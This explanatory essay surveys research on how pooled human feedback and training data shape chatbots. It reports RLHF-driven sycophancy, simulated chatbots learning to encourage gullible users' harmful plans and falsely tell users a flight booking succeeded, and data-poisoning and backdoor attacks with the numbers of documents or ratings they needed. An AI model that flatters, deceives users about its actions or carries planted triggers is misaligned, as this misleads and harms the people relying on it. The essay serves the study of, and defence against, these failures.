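Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects him, and let r be the answer's reward. If training reaches its exact optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by:

Cov(A, exp(b × r)) / E[exp(b × r)]

E is the average over the base model's answers, and Cov is the covariance. Tuning makes a chatbot agree with a false belief more often exactly when Cov is positive, which means that the exponentially weighted reward, exp(b × r), is higher on average for the base model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones.

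In the example with b = 10, if we set the correction's reward to zero, exp(b × r) is 1 for the correction and 7.44 for the agreeing answer. The average is 4.22 and the covariance is 1.61. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.38, which is the rise from 50% to 88%.

The paper then traces the reward back to the raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, it calculates ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. If the average over all such pairs is positive, agreeing answers get a higher average reward, and even weak optimisation makes them more common. This assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly. If it doesn't, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on how badly the formula fits.

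A majority for agreement does not quite guarantee this. Suppose the base model gives one correction half the time and otherwise picks equally among ten ways of agreeing. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer each of the first nine to the correction, but the tenth is offensive and only 1% prefer it. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with the correction, yet their average reward is slightly lower. With extremely weak optimisation, the chatbot would agree a little less often than the base model. But at b = 1 it would already agree 57% of the time, because it would nearly stop giving the offensive answer and give the other nine more often.

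This bias also survives when opinion in the pool is evenly divided. Suppose half the users support rent control, half oppose it, and all of them slightly prefer answers that take their side. Pooling their feedback cancels out their opinions on rent control but leaves their shared preference for agreement. The chatbot can please everyone by telling supporters that rent control works and opponents that it fails. Shapira and colleagues describe the bias as a preference for whatever view the user has signalled.

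They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when users rate answers to their own messages, since they are likely to believe any misconceptions those messages contain. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by comparing such ratings with those of independent raters.

### Testing the theory and correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first, and the reward models scored them all. The accuracy-first answers had the higher average score on most questions, but the supportive answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

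The scores predicted the effect of stronger optimisation. The researchers had a different model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

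Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects in 2023. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while choosing the highest-scoring of several answers reduced other forms. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so the raters' preferences can't fully explain it.

The 30% to 40% figure is uncertain. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have preferred an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion weights. And at least one question had no false belief to correct, since it asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue.

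Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement, and prove that it changes the tuned chatbot as little as possible in other respects. In the 55% example the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the difference in reward and leaves the chatbot agreeing half the time, as it did before tuning. The penalty prevents tuning from making sycophancy worse, but doesn't remove the sycophancy the base model already had.

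The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. This is fairly easy for arithmetic but much harder when a user only implies a belief or an answer supports it through selective emphasis. A program that detects agreement will make mistakes, and training may reinforce answers that benefit from them. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy.

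### Learning which users to flatter

In these examples, every rater influences the answer that everyone gets. But users may reveal a lot about themselves before they rate an answer, and a chatbot can learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

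The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models wrote the users' messages and backgrounds and rated the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but those whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the chatbot learnt to encourage them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

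A minority of 2% would have almost no influence if the chatbot had to answer everyone in the same way. Here, clues in gullible users' messages let the chatbot answer them differently, and only gullible users had rated those answers. Pooling therefore dilutes a group's ratings only if the chatbot can't distinguish that group's conversations from others. Using paid raters is safer in this respect, because the chatbot usually has no information about them and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

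Some weaknesses do affect nearly everyone. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learnt to say the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the total, but the chatbot did better on standard safety tests. They also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This often helped, but in the flight-booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learnt to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained chatbot scored no worse on these tests than the original.

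No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance how gullible users would respond. The experiment therefore shows how training on such ratings can affect a model, but not how many people would give them. The background descriptions also made the gullible users easy to identify, although the result held when the researchers stopped describing them as gullible. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learnt harmful behaviour.

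### What developers have changed since 2025

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releasing a model, and would let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. The second change would let a few testers overrule many satisfied users. The company also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with impulsive advice that users later regret, but less with comfortable false beliefs, which people can hold happily for years.

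Another option is to replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against written criteria. Shapira and colleagues see their results as an argument for this approach. But a single judge can have the same bias. When Meta's researchers asked Claude Opus to write criteria for 20 values, its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

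Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained copies of a small Llama model, some against criteria that emphasised each value and others against criteria that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. The gap was only 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, so optimisation gradually strengthened the bias. However, the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

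OpenAI also responded to the GPT-4o episode with more personalisation, such as a choice of personalities, because one default can't suit 500 million people. Letting users choose a blunter chatbot could reduce flattery, but telling the chatbot about the user seems to increase it. When the Meta researchers put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message, wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, so some models can evidently take account of who is asking without becoming much more agreeable.

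## How few contributors can change a pooled model?

Chatbots learn to flatter because most users slightly prefer it. If only a few people want a chatbot to repeat a particular lie, a large pool of contributors ought to dilute whatever they add. Researchers use the term "data poisoning" for adding contributions to training data in order to change what the model does.

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of a group steering a public chatbot. Microsoft designed it to learn from its conversations and released it on Twitter in March 2016. Users then worked together to make it post offensive remarks. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

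Some of the offensive tweets only repeated what a user had just told Tay to say. But the AI Incident Database describes a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler". The group had apparently changed what Tay told other people. Microsoft disclosed little about how Tay learnt, so we can't tell what share of its conversations the group supplied. Tay also learnt while it was talking to users, whereas developers now usually collect ratings first and train on them later, which gives them time to look for problems.

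### One user's ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested whether a single ordinary user could change a model that learns from batches of ratings. They mainly used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. Their simulated pool combined 1,800 rated answers from a public dataset of ordinary feedback with 200 hostile ones. In one test, the hostile ratings supported the claim that an invented animal, the wag, exists.

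The researchers first measured what an attacker could do with direct access to the training data. After tuning, the model chose the false claim in 97% of two-option questions and made it in 93% of answers to open questions. Ordinary users, however, can only ask questions and rate the answers. With ratings alone, the model chose the false claim 51% of the time in one version of the attack and 65% in another, up from 5% before tuning.

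With two options, 51% is about chance, so that version removed the model's preference for the correct answer without creating a clear preference for the false one. The attack was weaker still when the researchers asked open questions, as most people do. Ratings that supported the invented animal or false financial news had no effect on open answers in pools of up to 5,000, even when 40% of the pool was hostile. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, 16% of open answers contained the false claim.

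Programming was an exception. With the standard pool of 2,000, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding problems contained a security flaw that the hostile ratings had favoured. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to push a model towards something it already does sometimes than to override what it has learned. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in these experiments, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the manipulation.

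The number of hostile ratings seems to matter more than their share of the total. No single person supplies 10% of the ratings on a service with millions of users, which would be 100,000 ratings if the company trained on a million. But in the test with false financial news, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones made the model choose the false story 73% of the time, up from 34% before tuning. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do little to counteract the hostile ones.

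In a pool of a million ratings, 200 hostile ones would make up 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the smallest share tested in that experiment. The experiment also put every hostile rating into the training set, whereas a company that trained on one rating in 50 would use only about four of the 200. Commercial services may also have other safeguards, which outsiders can't test.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

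Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested dilution on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text, as developers do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 hostile documents into each training set, linking an unusual phrase to gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the phrase but wrote normally without it.

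The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share, the largest models would have needed more than 5,000 documents. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned a finished Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

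Clean documents don't dilute this attack because they almost never contain the phrase, so they don't teach the model another way to respond to it. However, a similar planted behaviour slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text alone. The behaviour in this attack was narrow and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the safety training given to real chatbots, or whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents.

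In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to train computer-operating models to produce a harmful command whenever certain text appeared. Hostile documents made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens of pretraining text, and all later training used clean data. Their largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger text, and on 10.5% with another.

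So clean training afterwards doesn't reliably remove a planted behaviour. But 0.1% of that text is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, close to Souly's amount, the largest model still produced the command in some tests. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant a complicated behaviour sometimes, but not reliably.

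The share can matter as well. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model did this after 500 hostile examples but not after 400. Adding more clean examples weakened the effect of 500 hostile ones, as the dilution argument predicts, but didn't protect the model against 1,500. With 1,500 hostile examples, the behaviour peaked at between 42% and 62% of answers at every pool size tested, up to 400,000 clean examples.

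Dilution also works against damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in error was roughly:

C × ε^a

C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halving the corrupted share divides the damage by 2^a. Every clean document helps offset the corrupted ones by teaching the model something about ordinary language, but a clean document about gardening doesn't contradict a claim about wags.

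### Subjects with few honest contributors

A language model's answer depends mostly on the training text that resembles the question, whereas a mean gives every contribution the same weight. Even if a model has learnt from a billion pages, its answer to a question about a village council in Moldova may depend mainly on a few dozen.

Suppose someone adds 250 documents, all making the same false claim, to a pool of a billion. They make up one in every four million documents. The table shows the chance that the model gives a false answer, assuming that all the honest documents on the subject agree, every document counts equally, and the model ignores text on other subjects.

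| Honest documents on the subject | False answers at a temperature of 1 | False answers near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 83% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0% |

Low-temperature sampling protects well-covered subjects but makes poorly covered ones worse. Real models don't separate subjects this neatly, and may assign a lower probability to a claim about a village council if it conflicts with what they have learnt about councils in general. But Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase was close to the case in the first row of the table, which helps explain why so few documents were enough.

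*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an open collection of training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24%. A government that wants to influence a model's answers about itself therefore already supplies a sizeable part of the relevant text, even though it supplies little of the whole pool.

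Waight and colleagues then continued training a model with 13 billion weights on such articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons (50% would mean no effect). The documents were added after the model's main training rather than mixed into it, so the experiment tested their influence but not how far other data would dilute it. But commercial chatbots show a similar pattern. In a blind test, nine people judged the answer to a question in Chinese more favourable to the government than the answer to the same question in English 75.3% of the time.

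Languages with little text online are even more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply up to 17.8% of all the web data for Uyghur. Governments were publishing in these languages long before chatbots existed, and most of this text is presumably meant to persuade people rather than influence chatbots, but its bias is still coordinated.

### Attempts to influence chatbots

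Some groups do seem to be publishing text so that AI models will learn from it. In 2025, researchers who had studied the Pravda network, a large set of pro-Russian websites, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with such text. They make their case in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building an open language model.

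*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. The files describe plans for imitation Wikipedias, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape what people and chatbots say about politics. One plan for Germany mentions 200,000 web pages and monthly efforts to "train" six AI platforms, according to *Росія намагалася маніпулювати відповідями ШІ* (2026), Fakty's Ukrainian summary of the investigation.

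Israel is involved as well as Russia. Gault (2026) reported in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* that an Israel-funded think tank was publishing AI-written essays to get chatbots to draw on them.

None of this shows that the efforts work. A contractor's proposal is partly an advertisement. Fakty notes that a web host blocked three of the imitation Wikipedias, which were part of a campaign against Armenia's prime minister. He won his election convincingly.

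Tests of chatbots have produced very different figures. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test of four chatbots the following month, in which 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited the network. Nearly all the citations were in answers to very specific questions that reputable media had not covered. The researchers blame these "data voids" rather than deliberate manipulation. However, their test used only 13 different questions, and a manipulator would have good reason to fill data voids deliberately.

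GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked at subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers it assessed. That rate is worrying for those subjects, but GDI chose them because they were weak points, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get such answers.

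In the largest test, *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) mainly blame a different cause, the way AI search assistants choose sources. They analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Of the Russian answers, 34.6% cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% of the English answers and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented subjects, which data voids can't explain, and didn't increase before the election.

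These tests also provide little evidence about training. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a page published this morning without any change to its weights. Its answer then draws on a very small pool, the handful of pages the search returned. If the chatbot simply summarises those pages, the millions of people whose writing trained it don't help much.

### Rigging a public ranking

A few people could also change chatbot rankings, which pool many people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between two answers, and developers have an interest in ranking high. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank.

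A few hundred votes out of 1.7 million can change a model's rank because each vote compares only two models and neighboring models often have nearly equal scores. The average model had taken part in only about 26,000 comparisons. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Raising the lowest-ranked model it considered by four places would take 381 votes, while raising the fifth-placed model as far would take 3,127, largely because popular models already have more votes. More honest votes do protect a model here, since they affect the same score as the false ones. Both papers rely on simulations, and neither shows that anybody has rigged the real ranking this way.

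### What defences achieve

Developers can filter out hostile contributions before training. The developers of TildeOpen excluded the Pravda network and websites under EU sanctions from their training data. Blocking sources this way works only if someone has already identified them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on ordinary websites could reach 0.13% of the documents in a widely used web crawl, about twice Wikipedia's share. The usual quality filters, which are designed to detect bad writing rather than false claims, didn't remove the planted text.

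Most planted text would never reach the final data, however. By the paper's figures, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into it. Automated posting could do that, but it would leave a much larger trace for defenders to look for than 250 documents would.

Limiting the number of ratings per account makes it harder for a single user to attack a model. If a developer accepted at most five ratings per account on any one subject, the 200 hostile ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment would have required 40 accounts. An organised group could still manage that, as could one person with 40 email addresses. Ranking sites also choose which models a visitor sees, so someone who wants to vote for a particular model may have to start many conversations before it appears, and the site can watch for that. But the paper on Chatbot Arena found strategies far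 more efficient than waiting for the chosen model to appear.

A developer can also give more weight to people who have been reliable in the past. For example, she could mix in questions with known answers and count a new account's ratings at a tenth of the usual weight until it has answered enough of them correctly. Then 200 hostile ratings from new accounts would count as 20. An attacker can still answer the test questions honestly and lie only about wags. Companies publish very little about how they weight users' ratings, so it is hard to say how well either defence works in practice.

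The training method may make a difference. Hillel and colleagues mostly used a method that learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers. With one that learns from choices between pairs of answers, they reported only 11% for the invented animal on multiple-choice questions. They describe the two results as comparable, but 11% looks much better than 51% or 65%. The 11% figure comes from one experiment, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

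Some aggregation rules limit how far any one contribution can move the result, as a median does with exaggerated guesses. The strictest such rule for trained models is differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect personal data. It adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out one contributor changes the probability of producing any particular model by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7 for one person and e^10, or about 22,000, for ten people acting together, so the guarantee soon offers very little protection against a group. The noise also makes the model worse, particularly on subjects that few people write about.

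Any rule that distrusts unusual contributions is likely to reject some accurate ones. If two historians are the only people who have written about a medieval abbey, their pages are just as unusual in the training data as two pages of invention. Requiring support from people who usually disagree, as bridging-based ranking does, won't help if nobody else has an opinion about the abbey. Someone has to check the historians' claims against a source, as an editor would before reverting a change on Wikipedia.

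## Which ways of pooling keep the benefit of numbers?

How a developer combines many people's contributions affects which biases remain in the result. The table compares a mean, a median and a majority vote with three alternatives.

| Rule | One person's quirk | A slant most people share | A group pushing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Cancels | Stays | Moves the result, especially if the group exaggerates |
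| Median | Cancels | Stays | Moves the result, but exaggerating doesn't help |
| Majority vote | Loses the vote | Wins the vote | Can tip a close vote |
| Bridging-based ranking | Mostly cancels | Stays if every camp has it | Fails unless the group wins over, or poses as, more than one camp |
| Weighting raters by reliability | Counts for less | May count for more | Counts for less if the group is small |
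| A separate model for each person | Stays in that person's model | Stays | Mainly affects the group's own models |

The ratings can't correct a bias that everyone shares. But if 80% of contributors share a slant and 20% don't, the two groups will keep disagreeing, and an aggregation rule can use that pattern.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

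Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how the program works out who has which viewpoint. It predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as:

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. The last term combines the rater's position on a viewpoint scale, f_u, with the note's position, f_n. It raises the predicted rating when the two are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

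The program adjusts all these numbers until its predictions are close to the actual ratings. It has no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, but people who rate notes alike end up near one another on the scale. A penalty discourages large values, and it is five times as strong for μ, i_u and i_n as for the positions. The program therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can, and a note gets a high i_n only if it has more support than the raters' viewpoints account for. X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40.

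Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another. A partisan note appeals to 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, while a broad note appeals to 65% of each. For the table, suppose also that the general level is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the program places the camps at +1 and −1.

| | Partisan note | Broad note |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the large camp | 90% | 65% |
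| Support in the small camp | 10% | 65% |
| Overall support | 74% | 65% |
| Position, f_n | 0.4 | 0 |
| The note's own term, i_n | 0.30 | 0.45 |

An average would favour the partisan note, but only the broad note reaches 0.40. If more members of the large camp joined, overall support for the partisan note would rise, but the note's own term would stay at 0.30 as long as the camps kept their positions.

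The protection depends on where the program puts zero. If it placed the large camp at +0.5 and the small one at −1.5, the same ratings would give the partisan note a term of 0.50, and that note would score higher than the broad one. The program has to infer these positions from the ratings, so a pool heavily dominated by one camp could weaken the protection for the smaller camp.

Bridging also doesn't correct a bias that both camps share. If left-wing and right-wing users both like praise for their business plans, a bridging rule will reward that praise.

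An organised group has a harder task than under a majority vote, because accounts that always vote together look like one camp. But its members could first build a record of voting with the other camp, then support the note they care about.

As a further defence, the 2022 version scored the notes twice. After the first round, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had scored badly. These filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless and hostile people, but probably also some who correctly disagreed with the majority.

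### What Community Notes has achieved

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method by showing misleading tweets to random samples of users, with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". The new method's notes also seemed more helpful than notes chosen in other ways, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans.

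The team used that survey to choose between several methods, so the chosen method's result was probably partly due to luck. In a larger survey the following April, the reduction was 26%. In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, users who could see the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

A persuasive note can still be wrong. The best evidence on accuracy is a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of those it examined entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes, cite this result in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They also cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The people who wrote the posts may not change much, according to *Community-based fact-checking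 does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

Notes often come too late to stop a misleading post from being shared. For about 30,000 notes on health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, criticism of such delays led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

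*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and found that X had shown 10.85% of the notes. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams but only 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Bridging therefore works least often on the subjects where people disagree most. Some of the notes X didn't show were no doubt bad, so these figures don't measure how many helpful ones were lost. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation in which it was known which notes were helpful, and found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of them. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the paper also found that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared.

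X's program places everyone on a single scale, which looks like left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second scale noticeably improved predictions of how people would rate notes. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left and right, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

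It isn't obvious that X should show more of the second group, since people do disagree about those notes. A rule that required agreement on both scales would show even fewer notes. But the result means someone has to decide which disagreements a note must bridge, and so far the choice of a statistical model's size has determined that.

Bridging also needs enough raters on every side. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X showed only 7.76% of the Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos allowed for the number of ratings, the gap in how often notes were shown disappeared. Even in widely spoken languages, a small minority of raters supplies most of the ratings.

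### When a machine writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that propose notes. Human volunteers still do all the rating, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended a few months earlier. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have raised the number of notes rated helpful each day by 86%. In June 2026, one program, the Community Writer from X's own company, SpaceXAI, wrote 52% of the notes X showed to everyone.

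Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

X showed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13% compared with 18%. This may be because they usually came later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

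These results measure approval rather than accuracy, and X rewards AI writers for approval. A program may submit 50 notes a day if the share of its notes rated helpful exceeds the share rated unhelpful by 10 percentage points, and 500 if the difference is 20 points. Parts of the Community Writer also learn from past ratings, so it could learn to write what raters in both camps find convincing, including mistakes that neither camp notices. Human writers also want approval, but they make different mistakes from one another. If one program writes half of the notes and misreads a certain kind of source, the same error can appear in all of its notes that rely on such sources.

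Written criticism may catch some of these errors. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another X feature in which an AI model drafts a note and volunteers can rate it and suggest changes. The model then revises the draft, so one person who knows the subject can contribute more than a rating.

### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also ask people what rules a model should follow, rather than how they rate its answers. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. An AI model compares answers using these principles, and its choices replace human ratings. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write such a list.

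Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. It then scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, so the sizes of the groups make no difference. The partisan note in the example above would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the broad note 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42.

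Polis found two groups, which agreed on most statements. The final list left out statements that divided the groups, such as one putting the common good before individual rights and another putting individual liberty before collective welfare. Bridging produced principles that nearly everyone could accept but gave Anthropic no guidance on some of the hardest choices.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public emphasized impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more, and tended to describe what a model should do rather than avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, but the two models had similar political leanings.

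Anthropic still decided whom to recruit, which statements to start with, which to remove, and how to merge and reword the rest into instructions for a model. It also decided what to do with the results. For Claude 3, released in 2024, it adopted one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise gave participants less say over the principles, but it led to changes in the Model Spec for the company's actual products. OpenAI's employees rejected one proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences. In both exercises, the company made the final decisions with advice from the public.

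### Choosing a voting rule deliberately

A reward model also applies a voting rule, although its developer may not have chosen it deliberately. Under certain conditions, the rule is in effect a Borda count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose the rule openly, using what economists and mathematicians have learnt about elections. It gives an example in which 23 people rank three options.

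| Number of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A method called ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

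Each option therefore wins under one of the rules, though nobody's ranking has changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions, unless it always follows one person's ranking. So developers have to decide which conditions matter most for a chatbot.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest one requirement should be that adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the result. Suppose 52% of raters want a chatbot to advise telling a friend about her husband's affair, and 48% want it to advise staying out of it. If the developer generates two versions of the first answer that differ only in wording, the 52% may split evenly between them. Under a rule that counts only first choices, the answer with 48% then wins. Chatbots often produce near-copies, so this could happen a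 lot. Near-copies also badly affect the Borda count.

Raters may also report scores they don't believe. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. The mean is 5, but by reporting 0 she can lower it to 4, which is closer to her view. The median is 6 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying.

Park and colleagues propose another solution, in which each rater reports how strongly she favours each answer and pays a charge that depends on her report. They set the charges so that she does best by reporting honestly. This works in their mathematical model, but it would be hard to charge people for rating an answer with a thumbs-up.

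Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways to build a deliberately chosen rule into training. In the simpler one, several people rank the same answers, the rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In the other, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines its predicted ratings.

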